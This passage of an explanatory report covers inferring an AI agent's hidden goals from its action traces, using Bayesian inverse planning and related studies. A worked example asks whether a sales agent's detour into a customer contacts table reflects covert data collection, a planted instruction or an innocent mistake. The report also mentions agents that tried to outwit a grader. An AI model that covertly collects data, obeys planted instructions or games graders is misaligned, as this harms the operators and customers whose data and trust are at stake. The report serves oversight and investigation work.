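A list of possible goals can also be too broad. Once an investigator allows subgoals, any path has a perfect explanation, because the agent may have wanted to visit every place it visited. Baker and colleagues give the example of a commuter whose small deviations on the way home might be stops at the market or the post office, or might mean nothing. Bayes' rule limits this problem as long as elaborate goals start with lower priors than simple ones, because an elaborate goal must then make the path much more probable to end up with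 a higher posterior probability.

In the third experiment, participants inferred a subgoal when the agent went well out of its way with no obstacle to explain it. They were more confident when paths from different starting points detoured through the same place. When the paths had no such place in common, participants expected the agent to go straight to its final goal. By this standard, one short visit to the contacts table is weak evidence that the sales agent had a subgoal there. Visits during several unrelated tasks would be much stronger evidence.

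These correlations measure agreement with people's judgments, which can be wrong. The mazes also made the problem easier than it usually is. Participants could see every obstacle and judge distances at a glance, and the researchers had told them that the dot was pursuing a goal. An investigator has to establish the obstacles, the distances and the existence of a goal separately. Baker and colleagues suggest inferring whether there is a goal by scoring models of purposeful movement against models of movement without a purpose.

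### A shortcut that needs two plans per goal

The full calculation requires the value of every available action in every situation along the path, for every goal. This is feasible for a small maze but not for a company's computer systems. The calculation also needs an unbroken record of the agent's actions, which investigators often lack. Ramírez and Geffner avoid both problems in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*.

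For each goal G, an ordinary planning program finds two plans. One is the cheapest plan that includes the observed steps O in the right order, with anything else in between. The other is the cheapest plan that doesn't include them. The first cost minus the second is the cost difference, Δ. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the probability of each kind of plan falls exponentially with its cost:

P(O | G) ∝ exp(−β × cost with the steps)

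P(not O | G) ∝ exp(−β × cost without the steps)

The agent must either take the observed steps or not, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the first expression by the sum of both gives

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ))

The likelihood is 0.5 if the steps make no difference to the cost of reaching the goal. It falls towards 0 if they are a detour and rises towards 1 if they save effort, reaching 1 when every plan for the goal must include them.

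Ramírez and Geffner explain that comparing the observed path with the best plan of all loses information, because it ignores whether a shortest route to the goal requires the observed steps or only allows them. For example, an agent on a grid, which can't move diagonally, begins by moving up. One possible goal is directly above it, and two others are above it to the left and right. Moving up is part of a shortest route to all three, so a comparison with the best plan can't tell them apart. But starting sideways would have added two steps to the route to the goal directly above, and none to the routes to the other two. Moving up is therefore stronger evidence for the goal directly above: at β = 1, the likelihood of that move is 0.88 given that goal and 0.5 given either of the others.

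The method also works when an agent wanders. In another example, the agent's path isn't the shortest route to any listed goal. An earlier version of the method accepted only perfect plans, so it would have ruled out every goal, whereas the newer one ranks the goals. Six steps into the walk, the cost difference is about 3.2 for goal A and 0.8 for goal C, which makes the path roughly seven and a half times as probable under C at β = 1. The agent eventually goes to E, which becomes clearly the most probable goal only near the end.

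One of the method's tests resembles investigating an AI agent. A simulated hacker attacks a network of up to 20 machines, with nine possible actions on each, and tries to break in, vandalise, steal information or do some combination of these. Each problem had about 15 candidate goals. Given only a tenth of the hacker's actions, the program always placed the true goal among its top-scoring candidates, with an average of 1.8 candidates tied for first place. Given half or more of the actions, it always ranked the true goal first, with no ties. These results are encouraging, but the simulated hackers followed the most efficient possible plans, and the true goal was always on the list of candidates.

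Ramírez and Geffner point out that the shortcut uses only the best plan of each kind, regardless of how many plans are equally good. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one contains the observed step, the formula gives a likelihood of 0.5, although an agent choosing evenly among the four would take that step a quarter of the time. Software tasks often have many equally short solutions, so the formula will often overrate goals for which the observed steps were one option among several.

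### The sales agent's detour in numbers

Suppose a closer look at the sales agent's trace shows that it took three steps to open the customer contacts. It requested access to the table, opened it and read the rows. The other four steps produced the summary. An investigator wants to score the three-step detour against two possible goals.

Goal A is the operator's task and nothing more. The best plan costs 7 steps with the detour and 4 without it, so the cost difference is 3. Goal B is to write the summary and also collect the contacts for some other purpose. The best plan that uses the table costs 7 steps. Without the table, the agent would have to piece the same details together from old invoices, say, at a total cost of 9, so the cost difference is −2. At β = 1, the likelihoods are

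A: 1 / (1 + e³) = 0.047

B: 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.881

The detour is almost 19 times as probable if the agent was collecting contacts. It would be a serious mistake to infer that the agent was probably doing so. With priors of 99% for A and 1% for B, the posterior for B is

(0.01 × 0.881) / (0.01 × 0.881 + 0.99 × 0.047) = 15.8%

So the operator's task is still much the better bet, even though the detour makes little sense as part of it.

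The answer is sensitive to β. The probability of B is only 3.9% at β = 0.5, which describes a sloppier agent, but 80% at β = 2. The investigator therefore needs a rough estimate of how often this agent wastes steps when nothing suspicious is going on, and its traces from routine tasks are the obvious source.

If those aren't available, the investigator can average over several values. Giving β = 0.5 and β = 1 equal weight gives B a probability of 6.6%. The same calculation raises the probability of β = 0.5 from 50% to 77%, because a wasteful step is also evidence that the agent tends to waste steps.

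So far the list contains only an obedient agent and one that collects contacts. Now add goal C, in which the agent misread the task and thought the summary should name the company's best customers. Assume it could have found the names just as easily in the contacts table or in another table. The cost difference is then zero, so the likelihood is 0.5. At β = 1, with 10% of the prior moved from A to C, the figures are as follows.

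| Goal | Prior | Cost difference | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the operator's task | 89% | 3 | 0.047 | 41.8% |
| B: collecting contacts | 1% | −2 | 0.881 | 8.7% |
| C: a misread task | 10% | 0 | 0.5 | 49.5% |

Adding C almost halves the probability of B, from 15.8% to 8.7%, although the investigator has learned nothing new about the agent. It also makes the probability of B less dependent on β. However rational the agent, the detour can't raise that probability above one in six, because C explains the detour half as well as B does and started out ten times as probable. In this example, leaving out a hypothesis causes a larger error than choosing β badly.

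The table scores only the detour, but the rest of the trace is evidence too. The finished summary contains no customers' names, which is evidence against C. If only one in five agents that had misread the task this way would have dropped the idea before finishing, C's likelihood falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the posteriors become 69% for A, 14% for B and 16% for C.

Nobody should take these numbers for measurements. The costs are invented, and the priors in a real case would be rough guesses. What the exercise does establish is the size of the task facing anyone who wants to argue from a single detour to a hidden purpose. They need a low prior to overcome, a believable β, and a reason to dismiss every dull explanation that fits about as well. (An operator might reasonably restrict access to the contacts at 8.7%, of course, since precautions don't require proof.)

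### Different sources, identical costs

Goal B describes what the agent wanted but not where the goal came from. It could be the agent's own goal or the content of a planted instruction. In both cases the agent needs the same contacts from the same database, so the best plan takes 7 steps with the table and 9 without it, and the likelihood is 0.881.

When two hypotheses have the same likelihood, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the investigator originally gave 0.7% to a planted instruction and 0.3% to an own goal, the detour raises them to 6.1% and 2.6%, and the ratio is still seven to three. A different β wouldn't change the ratio, and a longer path wouldn't either if both hypotheses call for the same actions throughout. The investigator can infer from the path that the agent was probably after the contacts, but not whether it was following a planted instruction or a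 goal of its own.

The operator may even have asked for them, through a forgotten standing instruction to keep an up-to-date copy of the contacts. If so, the costs are again 7 and 9, and this innocent explanation gets the same score as two alarming ones.

The path can help when the two explanations imply different goals, as they often do. Someone who plants an instruction to collect contacts usually wants to receive them, so we would expect the agent to send them somewhere after collecting them. An agent that hoards data out of habit has no need to send it. But the path only helps distinguish the goal "collect" from the goal "collect and send", and an agent could have either goal for either reason.

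To separate the sources of B, the investigator has to examine what the agent read as well as how it moved. Suppose the investigator initially gives a planted instruction and a goal of the agent's own a probability of 0.5% each, which rises to 4.4% each after the detour. The investigator then searches everything the agent read beforehand, using a method that would find a planted instruction 95% of the time, and finds nothing. The probability of a planted instruction falls to 0.2%, and that of the agent's own goal rises slightly to 4.5%. The search helps separate the two sources, which counting steps cannot do, but it does little to show that the agent had a goal of its own, since A and C remain far more probable. Rerunning the agent with different instructions can also help separate the sources.

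### Inferring beliefs along with goals

The calculations above assume the agent knew where everything was. A false belief can make a sensible plan look absurd, as it did when the agents attacking Hugging Face tried to outwit a grader that didn't exist. Bayesian theory of mind deals with this by inferring the agent's beliefs and goals together.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) explains this with the example of a student who leaves his office to look for a food truck. There are three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but he walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

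People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. They infer a desire for something that never appears in the scene. A method that considered only the trucks present would have to treat the walk as a pointless detour on the way to the Korean truck.

The model reaches the same conclusion by splitting the problem into parts. For a single action, the probability of a combination of beliefs, desires, perceptions and surroundings is proportional to

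P(action | updated belief, desires) × P(updated belief | perceptions, initial belief) × P(perceptions | surroundings) × prior

From right to left, the terms represent how plausible the combination was initially, what the agent would have seen from where it stood, what it would have concluded from that, and what it would have done given that conclusion and its desires. The last term uses the same softmax rule as before, except that the agent now plans using its beliefs about the world. Each step carries a small penalty, so a walk round the building counts as evidence.

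The researchers tested the model on 73 scenarios with 16 participants. Its estimates correlated with people's at 0.91 for the student's desires and 0.78 for his initial beliefs. They then removed parts of the model. A version that put no penalty on walking scored 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs. A version in which the student always knew which trucks were present scored 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs, so removing beliefs from the model also made it worse at inferring desires. An investigator who scores an agent's plan against the true facts, rather than what the agent believed, may likewise get both the belief and the motive wrong.

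A simple rule based on the student's movements did about as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but scored only 0.62 on desires. The researchers also excluded five other scenarios because no rational student would have behaved that way. The fit therefore applies only to paths that make sense under some combination of belief and desire, and an agent's trace may not be one of them.

The same reasoning can recover facts about the surroundings. In a second experiment, participants knew the agent's order of preference among three food carts, but not where the carts were or whether the two better ones were open. They inferred the locations from the agent's path alone, and the model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.91. If the agent looked in one place, then another, and came back to the first, people inferred that its second choice was in the first place and its last choice was in a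 third place it had never visited. Investigators with gaps in their logs can reason the same way about what an agent must have found.

An action trace is in one respect better evidence than a view of a student crossing a campus. It records what the agent observed after each action, so the investigator doesn't have to work out what the agent could see. Inferring what the agent believed is harder, because what it was shown is a poor guide. The model of the student assumes that the student notices everything in view and draws the right conclusions, but a language model can receive a long document and overlook half of it.

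Allowing for beliefs adds another hypothesis about the sales agent, that it was pursuing only the operator's task but expected the contacts table to contain something it needed, such as each customer's sales region. On this hypothesis, it looked, found nothing useful and carried on, much like the student returning to the Korean truck. If the agent believed that the summary required those regions, the detour was part of its most efficient plan and the likelihood is high. A high prior is harder to justify, because by Dennett's standard a false belief needs an explanation, and the name "customer contacts" gives no obvious reason to expect sales figures. The belief is more plausible if the operator's summaries usually break sales down by region.

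### Adding what people said

An agent's path is rarely the only evidence of its goal, because somebody usually told the agent what to do. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a model that uses both the path and the instructions in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*. A human principal and a robot assistant move around a grid with locked doors, coloured keys and four gems. The human wants one of the gems and may ask the robot for help. An outside observer hears any request, watches them both and tries to infer which gem the human wants.

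The model treats the pair as a single agent with one goal g and one joint plan. Its formula extends the earlier product by one factor for the instruction u:

P(g | u, actions) ∝ P(g) × P(u | plan for g) × P(actions | plan for g)

To find the new factor, the model computes the best joint plan for each gem and selects the actions the robot would have to perform, such as unlocking a door. A version of the language model GPT-3 then estimates the probability that a human requesting those actions would use the words the human actually used.

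In one scenario the human says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The human can reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is closer to a red door, so the observer can narrow the goal to the yellow or blue gem before anyone has moved.

Across 20 such scenarios, the model initially gave the true goal an average probability of 0.64 with the instruction and 0.25 without it, which is chance among four gems. Halfway through, the figures were 0.65 and 0.55, and by the last judgement they were 0.99 and 0.98. The instruction helped most early on, and by the end the actions were enough to identify the goal without it. People showed the same pattern, and the model's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without.

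An investigator can't simply apply this model to a suspicious agent, because it assumes that the human and the assistant share a goal, and the investigator is trying to find out whether they do. Given the sales agent's trace, the model could only explain the detour as part of a plan the operator had in mind.

The investigator can fix this by treating the operator's goal and the agent's goal as separate, with the operator's words as evidence of the first and the agent's actions as evidence of the second. Someone who wanted a copy of the customer contacts would be unlikely to ask only for a monthly sales summary, so the request is evidence against the operator wanting the contacts. The agent's path could not provide that evidence. The operator may still have asked for the contacts in a standing instruction written months earlier, so the investigator would need to score that text as well. The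 investigator can also test anything the agent read from a third party, by comparing how probable its wording is if the author wanted the contacts with how probable it is if the author didn't.

In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), the observer is an assistant called CLIPS, which infers a human's goal from their words and movements and then chooses how to help. If the human asks for "the red key" and there are three, CLIPS infers which one would be useful. On 30 problems in the same kind of grid, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 using the words alone and 0.31 using the actions alone. It also treats β as uncertain and averages over a range of values.

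An assistant that infers a human's goal while working alongside them can be misled by its own actions, a problem that matters to investigators too. Suppose the assistant has stood still so far. If it treats its inaction as part of a joint plan, it will infer that the human wants something that requires no help. But it stood still for its own reasons, so its inaction isn't evidence of what the human wants. CLIPS therefore infers the human's goal from the human's actions alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that an outside observer should count both parties' actions, but this works only when both are following a joint plan.

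An action is evidence about an agent's goal only if the goal influenced it. Before scoring a path, an investigator should therefore remove steps the agent didn't choose, such as a table loading automatically.

### What language models add to the calculation

Classical inverse planning needs a formal description of the world, a list of goals and a cost for every action. Researchers used to write all of these by hand, which is a large part of why the experiments take place in mazes. Language models can now do some of this writing.

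CLIPS and the model of Ying and colleagues use language models to supply one of the likelihoods, the probability that a person with a certain plan would use certain words. Both use older, simpler OpenAI models in preference to ones that write better. Ying and colleagues found theirs reasonably well calibrated, and CLIPS needed models that spread their probability over more of the possible wordings. If a model put nearly all its probability on one phrasing, any other phrasing would look like overwhelming evidence against the goal.

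Language models can also write the formal description. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) starts from a few sentences about a game show in which a player called Alice has to reach one of three trophies. A language model translates each sentence into code that fixes the layout, the rules or Alice's actions. The system generates maps that fit the description and discards translations that fail its checks. It then uses a conventional planner and Bayes' rule to infer her goal.

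In one version of the game, a key opens only doors of a different colour. The gold and silver trophies are behind a green door, the bronze trophy is behind a red door, and Alice picks up a red key. Her key opens the green door but not the red one, so she is after gold or silver, even though the matching colours suggest bronze. The system keeps planning separate from language, so the matching colours don't mislead it. It matched people's judgements better than a language model alone.

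The same division of labour could suit the traces of software agents, which are mostly text. A language model could use the operator's files and the tools' documentation to list possible actions, estimate how many steps each plan would take, and rate how natural a given database query would be for someone with a given goal. The arithmetic would be done outside the model, where an investigator can check it and change one figure at a time. If the estimate for the sales agent depended heavily on gathering the contacts from invoices taking five steps, anyone could check that figure by counting the steps.

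Supplying the list of goals is the least developed part of the method. In all of these experiments the researchers fixed the list in advance, as four gems, three trophies or up to a dozen household tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that checking every goal becomes unworkable when there are too many, and they suggest using language models to propose the promising ones. A language model can draft twenty reasons why an agent might open a table of customer contacts, including dull ones that a suspicious investigator would miss. But it may omit goals that nothing in its training would lead it to propose, and the agent's own goal could easily be one of these. Reserving some of the prior probability for unlisted goals is therefore prudent, even though there is no way to score a path against them.

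## Telling a purposeful detour from a mistake

The scoring formula accounts for only one kind of mistake, in which an agent knows the most efficient route to its goal but sometimes departs from it at random. Real agents more often go wrong because they never found that route. They forget what they have read or commit to a plan that can't work, and then have to backtrack. Judging whether a detour was deliberate therefore requires a better model of these mistakes and an estimate of how often the agent makes them in normal operation.

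### Why random slips are a poor model of error

Suppose an agent walks five steps down a corridor, away from its goal, and then turns back. Each wrong step makes its route two steps longer. If the agent can only go forwards or backwards, the formula at β = 1 gives each wrong step a probability of 0.12, and all five in a row a probability of about 1 in 40,000. But a single mistake, such as expecting a door at that end of the corridor, may have caused all five steps. If the agent makes that mistake one time in twenty, the formula understates the probability of the walk by a factor of about 2,000. An investigator who trusted the formula would look for a secret goal at the end of the corridor.

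The formula also works badly when an agent turns back. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a puzzle in which an agent fetches a key that seems meant for a yellow gem, then goes back for another key that it needs to reach a blue one. Human observers switched to the blue gem when the agent turned back. The formula kept favouring yellow because it assumes the agent slips at random, and such an agent is quite likely to undo its own steps.

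Ramírez and Geffner's shortcut assumes that the agent can still reach its goal, so it can fail when the agent has hit a dead end. If the agent has wasted its only key on the wrong door, the shortcut can't recognise the goal that the key was for.

### A planner that looks only a few steps ahead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replace the slipping agent with a bounded planner, which searches only a limited way ahead and then acts on what it has found. It works like this:

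1. The agent draws a search budget at random, which is the number of situations it will examine before acting. Medium budgets are the most common.
2. It examines situations one after another, favouring those that look cheap. The estimated cost f of a situation is the cost of getting there plus a rough guess at the distance left to the goal. The agent picks each situation with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where a larger γ makes the search more haphazard.
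3. When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the route to the last situation it picked, even if that is well short of the goal.
4. It follows this route without further thought, and plans again when the route ends or something unexpected happens.

An agent that plans with a rough guess makes systematic mistakes. If the guess leaves out locked doors, the agent may use a key on the nearest door and then get stuck at the next one.

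Sequential Inverse Plan Search uses this model to infer an agent's goal from its actions. It starts with several hypotheses, each made up of a possible goal and the beginning of a plan for reaching it. After each action, the method extends any plan that has run out, then gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the action and less to the others. When a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, it discards those with the least and copies those with the most. It can also propose new hypotheses, such as a goal close to the agent's current position or a fresh plan from the point where the old one went wrong. The probability of a goal is the total weight of its hypotheses. The method can explain five wrong steps by a single unlikely plan instead of treating them as five unlikely actions, as the old formula did.

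The researchers tested the method in four simulated settings against two versions of the older approach. The practical version had limited computation to work out the value of each action. The "oracle" version knew in advance which situations the agents would visit, which no real observer could know. The figures are how often each method ranked the true goal first, a quarter and three quarters of the way along the path.

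| Setting | Bounded planner | Practical baseline | Oracle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 53%, then 67% | 33%, then 92% | 42%, then 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74%, then 74% | 33%, then 33% | 44%, then 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks (5 goals) | 78%, then 91% | 42%, then 56% | 73%, then 96% |
| Network intrusion (20 goals) | 65%, then 87% | 5%, then 5% | 94%, then 100% |

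The bounded planner beats the practical baseline late in the path in every setting except the taxi. But the baseline's scores of 33% with three goals and 5% with twenty are no better than guessing, because its calculations never converged. This comparison mainly shows that the bounded planner needs less computation. The oracle baseline is ahead late in the path in all four settings, even with its crude model of error. The imperfect paths also came from the same kind of planner that the new method assumes, which gives it an advantage.

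Tests with people provide better evidence for the model of error. Five people produced paths in two of the settings. Three quarters of the way along these paths, the method ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in one setting and 73% in the other. In a pilot study, eight people judged the goals behind ten paths, six of which were wasteful or ended in failure. The method's answers correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the oracle baseline.

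### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

A bounded planner can choose a bad plan, but it never forgets its goal and always takes the step it intended. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) drops both assumptions. Its agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, fail to plan far enough ahead, or do something other than what it planned.

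In one example, an agent building a tower of lettered blocks to spell "pear" stacks them as "paer". People recognised the misspelling, but the older formula rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to build from "paer". In another example, an agent uses up its key on the first of the doors in front of a red gem and can't open the next. People named the red gem as its goal as soon as the agent unlocked the first door, although they knew the agent would never reach it. The formula's estimate shifted towards a yellow gem, the only one still within reach without a key.

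The full model's answers correlated with participants' answers at 0.87 across 16 paths in the gem puzzle (18 participants) and at 0.86 across 16 paths in the block puzzle (27 participants). The parts it adds to simpler models are most useful for long detours. Simpler models did slightly better on gem paths that contained only slips, and the older formula did well when an agent could undo a planning mistake in one or two moves.

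The length of a detour is a clue to the kind of mistake behind it. The researchers compare someone who turns back for their keys one step outside the house, which looks like a slip, with someone who turns back at the bus stop, which looks like a failure to plan. The sales agent's three-step detour is too long for a slip. If it had planned badly, it would probably have dropped the contacts once it saw they were useless. If it had confused its task with a similar one, customers' names might have appeared in a draft.

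People can correctly infer an agent's goal without understanding its mistake. Participants noticed an error in 81% of flawed gem paths and 70% of flawed block paths, but in the block puzzle they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. An investigator may likewise have good reason to think an agent was trying to write the summary but still misunderstand how it went wrong.

The details of these models may not apply to a language model, which doesn't search a map with a fixed budget. The warning against counting every odd step as separate evidence should still apply.

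### Measuring whether there is a goal at all

All of these methods choose among goals on a list, so they will name a likeliest goal even for an agent that has none. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. This turns Dennett's intentional stance into a number. For an agent that follows the policy π, the measure is

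MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log P_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E averages over the agent's behavior. P_β(a | s) is the probability that a noisy pursuer of the goal would take action a in situation s, and n is the number of actions available. β sets how noisy the pursuer is and is chosen to best fit the agent's behavior, so a clumsy agent can still count as having a goal.

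In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since avoiding it so reliably is no accident either.)

The measure can separate a goal from a habit. Suppose a company moves its customer contacts at random between two tables. An agent that always opens the first table gets the contacts half the time and scores zero for the goal of obtaining them. An agent that always opens the table holding the contacts scores 0.69 per choice.

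The score depends on how the investigator defines the goal. If the goal can refer to the agent's own actions, any agent that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because opening a table can be explained by a goal of opening the table. A useful hypothesis therefore has to specify an outcome, such as having a copy of the contacts. Easy goals give low scores. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid, an agent that headed for it perfectly scored lower, because more policies would have succeeded anyway. A stored log isn't enough to compute the score, since the method has to try other policies in the same environment.

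Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They imagine a mouse searching a grid that contains no cheese. Nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese, so it scores zero however hard it searches. They also ask how anyone could distinguish wanting cheese from wanting this piece of cheese, or wanting it now. They conclude that the score describes how well a formal model fits a system.

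The missing cheese is a serious problem in practice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to satisfy an extra grader that did not exist, and a measure based on the real test would not have detected that aim. An investigator has to score them against the test they believed they faced. The objection about objectivity is less serious, because an investigator only needs to know which description best predicts the trace. MacDermott and colleagues treat a score as the evidence that certain variables provide, and warn that a low score doesn't prove the absence of a goal.

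A low score may also reflect a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

They estimated those abilities by testing the models on parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements that it could repeat any number of times. All the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, took fewer measurements per block during a larger task than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

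An agent that skips a check may therefore be cutting corners without intending to sabotage the task. But the test covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score doesn't show whether the agent is half-hearted or has a competing goal, such as finishing quickly.

### A language model among useless keys

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, in grids where they could calculate every best move. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open rooms to mazes.

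The share of moves that were optimal fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. An agent with a goal and limited skill should behave roughly this way. The agent had no hidden goal that would explain the third of its maze moves that were suboptimal.

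Some of the agent's wasted moves followed a pattern. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. In another layout, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of those runs, against 76% in matched grids without a key. With at most 100 pairs of runs, that gap could easily be due to chance.

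Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't always suppress this association. They did not test this. If they are right, the detours were neither random slips nor part of a scheme. The comparison with the locked door suggests that the agent was less drawn to keys than a single run might imply, since it usually left the key alone when it had no use for it. An investigator who saw only one run might conclude that the agent wanted keys for something.

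The researchers also trained probes, small neural networks that read information from a larger model's internal activity, to reconstruct the grid as the model represented it. The reconstructions labelled about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures may therefore have happened because the model represented the grid imprecisely while still pursuing the goal.

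That figure probably overstates the case. The agent had only four possible moves, of which one or two were often optimal, so some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance. The probes also don't show that the model used the information they found. The model's choices didn't change when the researchers altered activity at the probed positions one layer at a time, only when they made broader changes across all layers at once.

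### How much waste is normal

Agents with real tools waste even more. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 traces of two Qwen3.5 models answering questions that required web searches, files and calculations. In 83% of the traces, the agent could have dropped at least one tool call or merged it with a neighbouring call. Overall, 68% of calls were removable in this way without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. The larger model was only slightly less wasteful than the smaller one.

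Most of the unnecessary calls were aimless searches, repeated checks of a confirmed result, or one lookup split into several. Ye and colleagues suggest that training encourages such calls by rewarding a correct answer without penalizing the search. The sales agent's unneeded look at a table would fit this pattern.

However, the calls were judged "removable" in hindsight. An agent can't know that a search will fail until it tries it. To decide whether a step was odd, an investigator should ask what the agent knew just before taking it. By that standard, fewer than 68% of the calls would look wasteful.

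Other studies find the same habits. In *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026), agents averaged 3.47 steps per question on a standard set, though many of the questions needed only two lookups. *TraceLite* (2026) reports that 42% of what coding agents observed overlapped with something else in the same trace. In one case, two different operations gave an agent the same list of code changes.

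Poor memory explains some redundant actions, so an agent that visits the same database table twice may simply have forgotten the first visit. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a small model a compact memory that keeps several possibilities open, such as where a missing laptop might be. In a simulated household, this cut the share of redundant actions by 17.7 percentage points.

Outright errors are common too. In the traces used in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), experts had already marked 570 errors in 117 research traces and 239 in 31 programming traces, or about five and eight per trace. Jia and colleagues judge an agent's goal, plan and actions separately, because an agent can reach the right result by a roundabout route, or faithfully follow a plan that could not work.

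Agents correct many of their errors, but the rate depends on the model and the task. In the traces that Duan and colleagues studied, agents recovered from 55% of errors in desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though one recovery took 78. A five-step detour that ends in a correction is therefore not unusual. On the desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 46%, so figures for one model are a poor guide to another.

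People tend to look for a purpose in wasted effort. In Baker and colleagues' maze experiments, for example, participants read an unexplained detour as a visit to a subgoal. This habit can mislead someone reading a language model's trace, because they may mistake a loop for determination. Everitt and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating a measurement, and Ye and colleagues describe agents that repeated a call until they hit the limit on calls.

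### Comparing a suspicious step with ordinary runs

An investigator should compare a suspicious step with what the same model does in many ordinary runs of the same task, not with what an ideal planner would do. Those runs need the same tools and similar data, and they must not include any text that might contain a planted instruction.

Suppose the investigator runs the sales task 200 times on a copy of the database, and the agent opens the contacts in 30 of the runs. The probability of the detour during ordinary work is then about 15%, compared with the 4.7% that the formula gave for the operator's task at β = 1. If the 1% prior and the 0.881 likelihood of the detour for an agent collecting contacts stay the same, the probability that the agent under investigation was collecting them falls from 15.8% to 5.6%. If the agent opens the contacts in only two of the 200 runs, that probability rises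 to 47%. The count includes detours caused by bad plans, misreadings and forgetfulness, so the investigator doesn't have to list these causes or choose a value for β.

A detour that never appears in 200 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so its absence doesn't rule out an innocent explanation. The investigator also has to allow for having picked out the strangest step in the trace. If each of 50 ordinary steps has a 1% chance of looking equally strange, about 40% of innocent traces will contain at least one. The investigator should therefore check how often ordinary runs contain any step as odd as this one.

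This method can miss a goal that the model acquired in training, because the ordinary runs will contain that goal too and the detour will look normal. The useless keys are a mild example, since fetching one is ordinary behaviour for GPT-OSS-20B. A high rate of detours in ordinary runs counts against explanations specific to the suspicious run, such as a planted instruction, but it doesn't rule out a goal learned in training. Running other models of similar ability on the same task can help. If they rarely open the contacts, the cause is probably this model's training, though training may have produced a bad habit rather than a goal.

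### Signs that a detour served a purpose

Repeating the same detour across unrelated tasks is one sign that an agent is doing it on purpose. Repetition within a single kind of task is weaker evidence, because an agent that misunderstands sales summaries will misunderstand them every month. Rewording the task may expose the misunderstanding.

Another sign of a purposeful detour is that the agent works around obstacles. Agents also do this constantly when recovering from errors in their assigned tasks, so the investigator should look at what the alternative routes have in common. If an agent was assigned to write a summary, but its alternative routes all lead to customers' details and some don't help with the summary, it is hard to believe the detour was a mistake.

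The most direct evidence is what the agent does with the results. An investigator can follow the contact details forward through the trace, checking whether the agent copied them to a file, put them in a message or used them in a later search. If it used them to match two spellings of a customer's name, the detour served the summary. If it saved them somewhere the summary didn't require, it probably collected them for another purpose. If it never used them, it most likely looked them up needlessly, as agents often do, unless the run ended before it could use them.

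## Unusual channels, odd timing and abrupt stops

An agent can do something ordinary through an unusual channel or at a strange hour, or stop halfway through a job without explanation. Counting steps doesn't help explain these oddities. Outsiders had to interpret all three in 2026, usually from partial records without the agents' instructions or chains of thought.

### Why an agent might use a strange channel

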